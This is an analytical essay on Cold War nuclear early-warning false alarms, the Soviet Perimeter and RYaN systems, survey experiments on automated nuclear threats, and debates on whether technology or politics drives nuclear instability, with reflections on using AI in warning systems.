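The data went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analyzed it and sent the results to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, this network had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

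The computers could not launch anything. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a Senate investigation, describes three stages of human review. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, who could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by the time of the report.

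### What people expected of them

According to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement for the radars asked for a network that aspired to 100% reliability and rejected false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. Fifteen minutes of warning would be enough for many bombers to take off, so the Soviet Union could not expect to destroy them on the ground. Wainstein and colleagues add that bombers could take off on an ambiguous warning and turn back later, whereas a launched missile could not turn back. During the 1960s, officials increasingly valued warning for the time it gave leaders to decide.

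Public alarm grew after the failures of 1979 and 1980. Schaefer wrote in *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in the magazine Science for the People, that computer errors had come dangerously close to starting a chain of events leading to nuclear war. Computer scientists in California founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the early 1980s, largely out of the same concern. Alan Borning, a member at the University of Washington, wrote the group's best-known study of the problem.

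Borning (1987) accepted that nuclear forces needed computers, because the strategies of the time left so little time for warning. The danger therefore came from the strategy as well as the machines. Specifications omit situations nobody imagined, programmers make mistakes, parts wear out, and operators misunderstand what they see. Borning concluded that nobody could be confident enough in such a system to justify launch on warning.

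The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later secretary of defense, complained that warnings of this kind were more common than advice on how to make failure less likely. But he also took seriously the idea that some uncertainty would remain no matter how good the equipment and training were, because nobody had experience of nuclear war.

David Parnas, a software engineer, made the strongest case about the limits of testing. In June 1985 he resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, and explained why in a series of short essays. He argued that the software would have to work the first time it was used in a war, and that no peacetime test could reproduce the conditions it would face. Programmers could only guess at the enemy's decoys and tactics, and the battle would be over before they could correct a mistake.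 The remaining panel members replied that the software was feasible if designers kept the system's parts loosely connected, so that one failure would not disable the rest. Contributors to an email digest on computer risks edited by Peter Neumann (1985) soon took up the argument, and also discussed whether a computer could declare war.

The United States never built the defense that Reagan described, so neither side's prediction was tested. Parnas's argument applies only partly to warning computers. They run every day, so engineers can discover false alarms in peacetime and fix their causes. But testing whether the computers would correctly report a real attack is as hard as testing Reagan's missile defense would have been.

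### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On October 5, 1960, days after the Thule radar site began operating, the moon rose into the radar's lower fan. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, long enough for the equipment to register it as a later pulse's echo off something much closer. The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time.

But the computer predicted no points of impact, and officers at both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The moon took about 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper one, far longer than a missile would have. Engineers then installed a filter that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer.

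Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* refers to dozens of incoming missiles. Neither figure appears in the accounts by Ray or Wainstein and colleagues. If the signals indicated an attack with near certainty, the system should also have been able to estimate where the missiles would land.

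Maintenance equipment and vehicles near the antennas later caused more false alarms, so the Air Force moved the equipment into shielded rooms and fitted the vehicles with suppressors. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both radar fans until engineers installed another filter in July 1961. The designers had planned for meteors but apparently not for the moon, and they discovered several other problems only when an alarm sounded.

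### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

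In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a White House military aide, passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the satellites and radars. Within a minute, officers there noticed that these sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

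By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. No nuclear forces went on higher alert. In a well-known story from a memoir by Robert Gates, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a phone call at three in the morning and called twice more before reporting that the alarm was false. Notes released in 2020 cast doubt on this story, and three calls would have been hard to fit into Brown's six minutes.

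Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called parts of his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, privately considered the reply's language insulting. He also wrote that false alerts were not rare and that officials were complacent about them.

Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without advance coordination had made a repeat impossible. On March 5, 1980, equipment treated a simulated target as real during a simulation at a West Coast radar that was not yet in service. NORAD called a missile display conference about a minute later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The more lasting remedy was a separate test center, which opened that September, cost $16 million, and let programmers work away from the live system.

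### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3, 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and later a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the second conference triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

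Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognized the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers changed in no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Returning to normal took longer. Captain Victor Budura's military timeline in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) shows about half an hour between SAC's alarm and the end of the last conference. It also mentions a smaller version of the same failure on May 28.

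On June 6, NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find its cause, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO counted another threat assessment conference for June 6, but Hart and Goldwater did not. The senators were probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), also says the alarm stayed below that level.

NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data, and a display that let its officers see for the first time what they were sending to other command posts. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. These changes would help even if the chip was not the only problem. Brown had told Carter that tests could not make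 the suspected chip fail again, although a contractor later concluded that it was the cause.

Officials disagreed about how serious the alarm had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, since people had corrected the machine and there were many steps between starting an engine and attacking. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments can be true, because a bomber takeoff would have been a premature reaction but not an attack. It could still have alarmed Soviet officers, especially in a crisis.

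Officers had handled the false data well, but the senators also worried that the officers might not recognize a real attack if false data arrived just before it.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The satellite's sensors had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of missile engines. No official Soviet report on the alarm is public, so the usual account relies on later interviews and memoirs.

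Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm to be false. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that Petrov did not pass the warning up the chain of command, but in later interviews he described reporting it to superiors as a false alarm. There is no good evidence that the warning reached Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. Engineers reportedly reduced such false alarms by comparing the data with those from a satellite in a different orbit.

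Petrov was sensible to doubt a warning because it showed only a small attack, but that reasoning would not have exposed the American error of 1979. The simulation behind that error showed a huge attack because its designers had tried to make it realistic. Checking other sensors could help in both cases.

### How often the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater published these official counts of conferences:

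| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences dealt with physical events that the sensors had really detected, or with changes to the sensors themselves, so it would be misleading to call them false alarms. The 147 conferences about possible threats are closer to what most people mean by the term, and they averaged about one every four days. NORAD also estimated that a computer or communications fault sent out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of these faults before June 1980.

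Computer systems caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months, one through the simulation and one through the chip. Real objects in the sky caused the other two. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and in March 1980 a missile from a Soviet training launch briefly appeared to be heading for North America. According to GAO, false events were still occurring in 1985.

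### Why a rare false alarm is still probably false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. That would be much better than the American record in 1979 and 1980. Over a million days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be real only about 1% of the time:

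P = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, there would still be about ten for each attack, so an alarm would be real only about 9% of the time. But operators might go their whole careers without seeing a false alarm, and they could easily trust the system far more than before.

Operators' greater trust in a better system could cancel the improvement. If they believe 5% of the original system's false alarms, they are fooled once every 200,000 days on average. If they trust the better system so much that they believe 50% of its false alarms, they are fooled just as often.

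A second sensor does more than a moderately better first one, provided the two fail for different reasons:

| Warning system | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor, false alarm one day in 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, false alarm one day in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors of the first type, both reporting an attack | 99% |
| The same two sensors, if one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a shared fault | 9% |

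These results also depend on the assumed chance of attack. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand per day, an alarm from the first system has about a 91% chance of being real. Officers in 1979 and 1980 had good reason to doubt the warnings they saw, partly because no war seemed near. In a crisis, they would be right to take the same warning more seriously. But leaders who overestimate the enemy's hostility would also be more likely to believe a false alarm.

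### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. In the 1980s it responded with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not contact the leadership, it gave officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Those officers could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the ICBMs.

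Accounts disagree mainly about how much those officers could decide. Some popular accounts describe a machine that would launch by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semiautonomous because people had to switch it on and people in the bunker made the final decision. Soviet designers apparently considered a fully automatic version, but the available accounts suggest that the military did not adopt it. Still, officers who had lost contact with Moscow and knew of nuclear explosions might have felt that the machine had already decided for them. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, was uneasy about a system that was so automated and gave launch orders to so few people. The National Security Archive points out that only Russian records could show how Perimeter developed.

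Perimeter might also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A false radar or satellite warning would not trigger it, because it required both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, argued that leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, rather than launch immediately for fear of losing any chance to retaliate. The argument is plausible, but it requires leaders to trust the system, and an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure could still trigger it by mistake.

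In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own automated response system using AI. They argued that newer weapons, such as hypersonic and stealthy missiles, would leave too little time for a human to decide. That argument is weaker for the United States than for a state without ballistic missile submarines, because the American submarines can retaliate after an attack on the country.

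### RYaN and Able Archer

RYaN, also called VRYAN, was a Soviet intelligence program meant to predict an American first strike. Agents abroad watched for signs of war preparations, and a computer model compared Soviet power with American power. According to a 1990 report on the Soviet "war scare" by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model's scale set American power at 100. The operators thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike with a score of 60, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45.

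This was a poor way to predict an attack, since a country can become weaker relative to its enemy without the enemy deciding to strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on the board's report, add that officials gave the model selective data that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. They write that this bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise to practice procedures for using nuclear weapons.

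The historian Simon Miles disputed much of this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives from former Soviet bloc countries, he found that RYaN was barely working in 1983. Soviet officials were still planning much of it, and their allies' intelligence services built up their parts mostly after the Able Archer exercise. If Miles is right, RYaN's computer could hardly have convinced Soviet leaders that the exercise was cover for an attack.

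The Soviet military did react to the exercise. American intelligence reported that some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland, including nuclear-capable aircraft, went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. The board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", but the public evidence does not show that Soviet leaders were preparing to strike first. They could have feared American intentions and ordered a precautionary alert without using a computer.

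RYaN is therefore weak evidence that a computer nearly caused a war. But it shows how a model can turn a government's fears into numbers, which could make those fears seem more objective than they are.

### What carries over to AI

The false American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were easier to expose because the command posts received data by more than one route. In June 1980 SAC could compare NORAD's false reports with data that came directly from satellites and some radars. An AI system that combined all the sensor data into one estimate might be more accurate on ordinary days. But if it interpreted both the satellite and radar data, one error could affect both. Agreement between the two sensors would then be much weaker evidence, as it is for the pair with a shared fault in the table. Designers could reduce this danger by giving officers the original sensor data on separate equipment.

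Officers also needed time to check warnings. They took almost six minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm, and missiles from a nearby submarine might land only a few minutes after that. AI could help by comparing records from every command post and flagging contradictions, such as NORAD reporting 200 missiles when its radars had detected none. It could also learn to recognize sunlight on clouds and other harmless heat sources, which might have prevented some of the 147 conferences. The time saved would help only if commanders used it to check the warning rather than to decide sooner.

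Automation bias could make the next false alarm harder to catch than the one caused by the faulty chip. The chip produced random numbers that differed between command posts, whereas an AI error might be the same everywhere and come with a convincing explanation. The 1979 alarm is the better comparison, because the simulated attack looked realistic enough that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognize it as false. If officers were also overconfident, as Horowitz expects when a technology is new, they might be slower to look for contrary evidence.

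A harder problem is that a warning AI would have to learn from simulated attacks. It might then give another simulation, such as the one in 1979, a very high threat score, because both simulations reflect what planners expect an enemy to do. Programmers of older systems also lacked data on real attacks, but they could usually trace a decision through the rules they had written.

Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues for keeping AI out of critical nuclear systems because engineers cannot adequately assure its safety. It also recommends using hardware instead of software where the hardware is easier to assure. A complete ban would rule out using AI to detect errors. A narrower rule could let AI flag a warning as possibly false but not issue warnings or hide sensor data. Officers might still wrongly dismiss a warning of a real attack because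 the AI had flagged it.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

A government might automate nuclear launch, even if it did not trust the machine, to make its threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schelling compared confrontations of this kind to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automating launch could similarly force the other side to back down.

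Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the ambiguous version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In another version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon when Russian warning systems detected NATO's action. In both versions with a nuclear threat, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

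In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public read the ambiguous threat and then one of the explicit ones. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% after the ambiguous threat to 56% after the explicit one. Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation added to the effect. People who read about automation put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. About 20% of the first group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of the second. The first group also put the chance of an accidental launch, without NATO provocation, more than 13 percentage points higher.

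The wording may have exaggerated the difference, since it stressed that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped it for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but its additional effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used the revised wording with 117 members of Parliament, who read all three versions:

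| Members of Parliament | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying it, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The members did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, or significantly more likely to cause an accident, than the one that left the decision to Putin. Yet their support for defying the automated threat was about nine percentage points lower. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

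Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), summarizing the study in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The results for members of Parliament don't support a claim that strong, at least when the automated threat is compared with an equally explicit threat from Putin. The surveys also told participants that the system was real and switched on, whereas leaders in a crisis might suspect a bluff or believe that Putin had kept a way to stop the launch. Leaders would also have advisers and allies, and more time than the few minutes participants spent on a questionnaire.

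The experiments still suggest that coercion could be a motive for automation, one that has little to do with faster or more accurate warning. Perimeter could not have coerced anyone while it was secret, because an enemy has to know about an automatic system to fear it. A government that wanted to use one this way would have to announce it, persuade others that it worked and leave it switched on during a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

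## Does technology or politics drive instability?

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has found signs that when new technology raised the risk of nuclear escalation in the past, it was mostly because leaders deliberately used it that way. A government might, for example, automate its nuclear launches to frighten a rival. If she is right, comparing AI with missile guidance or warning computers overstates the role of technology. The record partly supports this, since politics explains the rise and fall of Cold War tension better than weapons do. But that doesn't show that weapons would have made no difference in a serious crisis.

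### Talmadge's three Cold War cases

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Talmadge examined how a war might escalate once it has begun. Escalation can be vertical, meaning the fighting grows more intense, or horizontal, meaning it spreads to new places. It can also be deliberate, as when a leader tries to make an enemy back down, or inadvertent, as might happen if a conventional attack made the enemy fear for its nuclear weapons.

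Technology could cause escalation independently, with a new weapon creating pressure that no leader wanted. Or it could be what social scientists call an intervening variable, a link between a cause and its effect. Leaders would first decide to threaten escalation and then look for weapons that let them do it. Talmadge looked for evidence of both in NATO's early nuclear plans, in precision targeting and in attacks on command and control.

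NATO adopted the strategy MC 48 in December 1954. Its members did not want to pay for an army as large as the Soviet one, so they planned to use nuclear weapons from the start of a major war in Europe, even if the Soviet Union had not used them. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of Talmadge's article, the technology needed to carry out this threat was still rudimentary. By the time the technology was good enough, policymakers were growing more cautious about escalation. If technology had been driving the strategy, the threats should have grown as the technology improved.

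The case is good evidence that NATO did not need advanced weapons to adopt an aggressive plan. It is weaker evidence that technology did not matter, because Soviet weapons were improving too. By the late 1960s a nuclear war would have destroyed American cities as well as Soviet ones, which gave Western leaders a reason for caution.

According to Grauer's (2020) summary in *Article Review 137*, Talmadge concludes from all three cases that the technologies alone rarely created incentives to escalate. The technologies resulted from decisions by political and military leaders, and could then speed up pressures that had other causes.

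The threat to Soviet command and control required both accurate missiles and a decision to aim them at command posts. In July 1980 President Carter signed PD-59, a directive that gave more weight to Soviet leaders and command posts as targets. Accurate missiles made such attacks more practical, and the Soviet Union developed its Perimeter system because it feared losing its leadership in a first strike.

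Talmadge concluded that technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. *Prying the Bond that Ties* (Ruscoe, 2019) found that nuclear capabilities were sometimes sufficient, but not necessary, to change strategic stability between the superpowers between 1957 and 1967. These conclusions sound like opposites partly because the studies measured different things. Ruscoe counted moves toward or away from war, some of which happened for reasons unrelated to weapons, while Talmadge looked at escalation in which a particular technology might have played a part. They also disagree about whether weapons alone can ever be sufficient, which Ruscoe accepts more readily.

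### Learning from wars that did not happen

In *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge (2023) wrote that the basic difficulty is studying how technologies that do not yet exist affect nuclear escalation, which almost never happens. She chose past cases in which a new capability first appeared and checked for specific ways it could have led to escalation. Researchers can then compare what leaders planned before and after the new weapon arrived. But the Cold War cases can't show what those leaders would have done in a nuclear war, since none occurred.

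The absence of a war is weak evidence that a new weapon did not raise the risk of one. Suppose the weapon either left the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.1% or raised it to 0.5%, and someone initially considers these equally likely. The chance of 30 years without a nuclear war is about 97% in the first case and 86% in the second, so after 30 such years they should still see a 47% chance that the weapon raised the risk. Yet the higher risk would have made a war during those years almost five times as likely.

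Plans and documents are therefore better evidence than outcomes. Talmadge reported a preliminary finding in 2023 that policymakers had usually created the link between new weapons and escalation deliberately.

A risk can be real even if officials created it deliberately. NATO wanted Moscow to believe that a conventional war might become nuclear, and the surest way to convince it was to make that partly true. The US Navy's announced plan to attack Soviet missile submarines was another risk that officials chose to run. Talmadge does not dismiss such dangers. Dizikes, in *Studying war in the new nuclear age*, reports her interest in how conventional operations might put pressure on an enemy's nuclear forces, which is also the main concern of people who put more blame on weapons.

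### The 2019 special issue

Talmadge's article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that she edited with Todd Sechser and Neil Narang. The editors divided strategic stability into peacetime, crisis and wartime stability. Wartime stability concerns the incentive to escalate once a war has begun. They doubted that new technology would have one clear effect on all three.

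Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that a cyber arms race could favor attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. About nine flaws are usable if each side finds 10% of them, about 25 if each finds half, and about nine again if each finds 90%. If AI gradually improves both sides' searches, nuclear command networks might therefore be in the most danger partway through that improvement.

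Jacquelyn Schneider argued that a crisis is more dangerous when armed forces depend on a few central information systems that an enemy can attack, and less dangerous when their networks are spread out. Horowitz thought that fast autonomous weapons could encourage a first strike, but that commanders might hold back because they did not know how well their own weapons would work or how the enemy's would respond.

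Grauer praised the collection but objected that its papers define strategic stability differently, which makes their findings hard to combine. Grauer also objected that they tend to study one technology at a time, whereas armed forces will use several together. This second objection matters for Talmadge's cases. Precise missiles and a plan to attack command posts might each do little to encourage escalation, but together they could threaten a government with the loss of its leaders in the first minutes of a war.

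### How weapons can constrain leaders

Robert Jervis gave the classic explanation of how weapons can create danger between states that both want peace. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), he argued that the danger depends on whether the available technology makes it easier to attack or to defend, and on whether a state can distinguish its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attacking is easier and the weapons look alike, even a peaceful state has to arm, and its rival cannot tell that it is peaceful.

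Jervis thought that nuclear weapons had largely solved this problem for the superpowers. Once both could retaliate after any attack, neither could gain much by striking first or building more weapons. According to this view, known as the theory of the nuclear revolution, technology is also the main influence on stability, but it helps keep the peace.

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could push leaders toward decisions they did not intend or want to make, unless they recognized the pressures and guarded against them. Leaders' aims at the start of a war would then not reliably predict how it ended.

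Even arguments of this kind include political causes. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* gives three reasons why nuclear command systems are increasingly at risk. Technology has made them easier to find and attack, the way the United States now fights conventional wars puts them in more danger, and nuclear doctrines demand more of them. Governments could change the last two without new technology.

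Gavin argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that politics drives instability more than technology does. Kroenig also puts politics first, and expects AI to serve whatever aims a government already has. Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in 1961 that the superpowers were to some extent "trapped by our military technology". Gavin replies that the wars that shaped this fear are poor examples of it. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, but it followed a long diplomatic confrontation that both governments knew was likely to end in war. He adds that most historians no longer think mobilization timetables alone caused the First World War.

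The nuclear era offers similar examples. In 1963 the superpowers eased their dispute over Germany through unspoken bargains. Washington would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and Moscow would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. The United States then had a large nuclear advantage, which, under the doctrine of mutual vulnerability, should have made the balance unstable. Relations deteriorated in the 1970s, after SALT I, though the balance was by then much more equal.

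Gavin also discusses the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile that the Soviet Union aimed at Western Europe from the late 1970s. American negotiators had described mobility as stabilizing, yet the missile set off a major political crisis. This is a good reason not to judge a weapon only by whether it can survive an attack. But the crisis was also partly technical, because the SS-20 could reach Paris and Bonn but not Washington, and West Europeans feared that the United States might stay out of a war that did not threaten its own cities.

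### Green's explanation of the arms race

Both superpowers kept building weapons suited to a first strike, which is puzzling if neither could escape retaliation. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that American leaders did so because they doubted that the stalemate was secure. Green had reviewed about 20,000 pages of archival documents to study American decisions between 1969 and 1979. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues debated the book with him in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

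In Green's theory, a small technical change can leave a state unsure whether it could still retaliate, so it has to keep investing. A state can also gain by creating the same doubt in a rival. Even if the rival never loses its ability to retaliate, it may become more cautious or spend heavily to protect its weapons, and the state's allies may feel safer.

How a state competes depends on its domestic strengths. The Soviet government could produce missiles in large numbers, while the United States was better at advanced technology, so American leaders favored treaties that capped the number of weapons but left their quality mostly unrestricted. Green found that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger even told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

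The balance seems to have been delicate for Moscow. In November 1976 a State Department assessment projected that, once the MX was deployed, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90% of Soviet strategic warheads, though that would still leave about 900 from a force of 9,000. A former intelligence official told Green and his coauthor Austin Long that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed the entire deployed Soviet submarine fleet "on a signal", but the official was anonymous and nobody could test the claim.

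Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory that Green attacks, conceded that Soviet submarines had been more vulnerable than outside analysts knew, and that the theory would probably need some revision. But he found few documents in which American leaders said they wanted better counterforce weapons to remove the Soviet ability to retaliate. The leaders seldom asked how many Soviet weapons would survive. Glaser also thought Green underrated the influence of the armed forces, whose support presidents needed to get a treaty through the Senate.

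Green replied that leaders had little time, that many of the best studies remain secret, and that an open endorsement of such a goal would have leaked, and Congress would have rejected it. He added that if generals had forced the policy on unwilling civilians, the records should contain more complaints than they do.

Glaser raises a serious objection to the claim that the competition was rational, because a leader who wants an advantage but rarely asks how many enemy warheads would survive may be acting out of habit. Green is more convincing on the narrower point that civilian leaders wanted these weapons too. His account also gives both technology and politics a role, because technical change makes governments anxious, but exploiting a rival's anxiety is a political choice.

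Fiona Cunningham raised the case of China, which for decades kept a small arsenal and did not try to match either superpower. Green admitted that he could not explain this. He also accepted that his theory would be wrong about China if its current buildup stopped well short of an ability to destroy American society. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) notes that in 2022 the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. The buildup so far supports Green's theory, but China might build the same force if it only wanted to be sure it could retaliate despite better American weapons.

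Avey reviewed Green's book alongside three others that criticize the theory of the nuclear revolution, and took a more hopeful point from them. Parts of these books suggest that fear of inadvertent escalation still discourages nuclear states from fighting each other. The danger Posen described may therefore help prevent wars, as long as leaders are aware of it.

### The late 1980s as a test

Weapons and politics usually change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the late 1980s they moved in opposite directions:

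| Year | Weapons | Political relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | First American Pershing II missiles reach West Germany | Soviet negotiators walk out of arms talks in Geneva |
| 1986 | MX enters service | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik |
| 1988 | More accurate Soviet ICBMs enter service | Gorbachev announces a cut of 500,000 troops |
| 1990 | Trident II enters service; Soviet ICBMs carry about 6,300 warheads | Moscow accepts a united Germany in NATO |

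The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated the SS-20 and the Pershing II but left the ICBMs alone. Tension had largely disappeared before START I, signed in 1991, began to reduce them. Accurate, multiple-warhead missiles are therefore not enough by themselves to keep rivals close to war. They may still make a crisis more dangerous, but the superpowers had no serious crisis in those years to test that claim.

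Weapons largely set the threshold for striking first, while politics has more influence on how likely an enemy attack seems. In the example of Schelling's problem of mutual fear, the threshold was a 20% chance of enemy attack if most enemy missiles were vulnerable, and 95% if most would survive. When leaders put the chance of attack at one in 10,000, it is far below both thresholds. If a crisis raised it to 30%, they would be tempted to strike first only if most enemy missiles were vulnerable. The late 1980s showed only that politics can keep the perceived chance of attack very low while the threshold is also low.

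Weapons may also have helped change the politics. In *Variable MADness*, Long argues that by the early 1980s Soviet leaders acutely feared they could not preserve their deterrent against American technology. The CIA estimated that defense took 16% to 18% of Soviet output, probably at least double the American share. If this burden pushed Gorbachev toward a settlement, American missiles contributed to the thaw. A commenter on the essay disputes this, arguing that the Soviet Union could easily have kept enough weapons to retaliate, and that maintaining parity with the United States was harder.

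The timing fits either a technological or a political explanation. But similar American programs were under way during both the hostility of 1983 and the agreements of 1987, so they cannot explain the change on their own. Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 explains it better, though another leader facing the same military costs might also have sought agreements.

### What the two views predict for AI

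Neither Talmadge nor Jervis made a forecast for each pair of nuclear rivals, but their arguments imply different ones:

| Rivals | If technology matters more | If politics matters more |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Russia prepares to launch sooner as American tracking improves, even if relations are better | Russian readiness follows disputes over Ukraine and NATO |
| United States and China | China relies more on launch on warning, even if Taiwan is quiet | The danger depends mostly on whether a war over Taiwan begins |
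| India and Pakistan | Better Indian sensors make Pakistan readier to fire early in any crisis | Kashmir and terrorist attacks cause crises, whatever the equipment |
| United States and North Korea | North Korea lets more officers order a launch as its missiles become easier to find | North Korea does so only if it expects an invasion |

The war in Ukraine gives some support to the political view. Trinkunas and Lin note that new weapons used there, including hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons, have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. The Biden administration seriously feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in the fall of 2022, but Russian forces were then losing ground, which is enough to explain the fear without any new technology. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That is encouraging,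 although bombers are only a small part of Russia's ability to retaliate and the attacker was not the United States.

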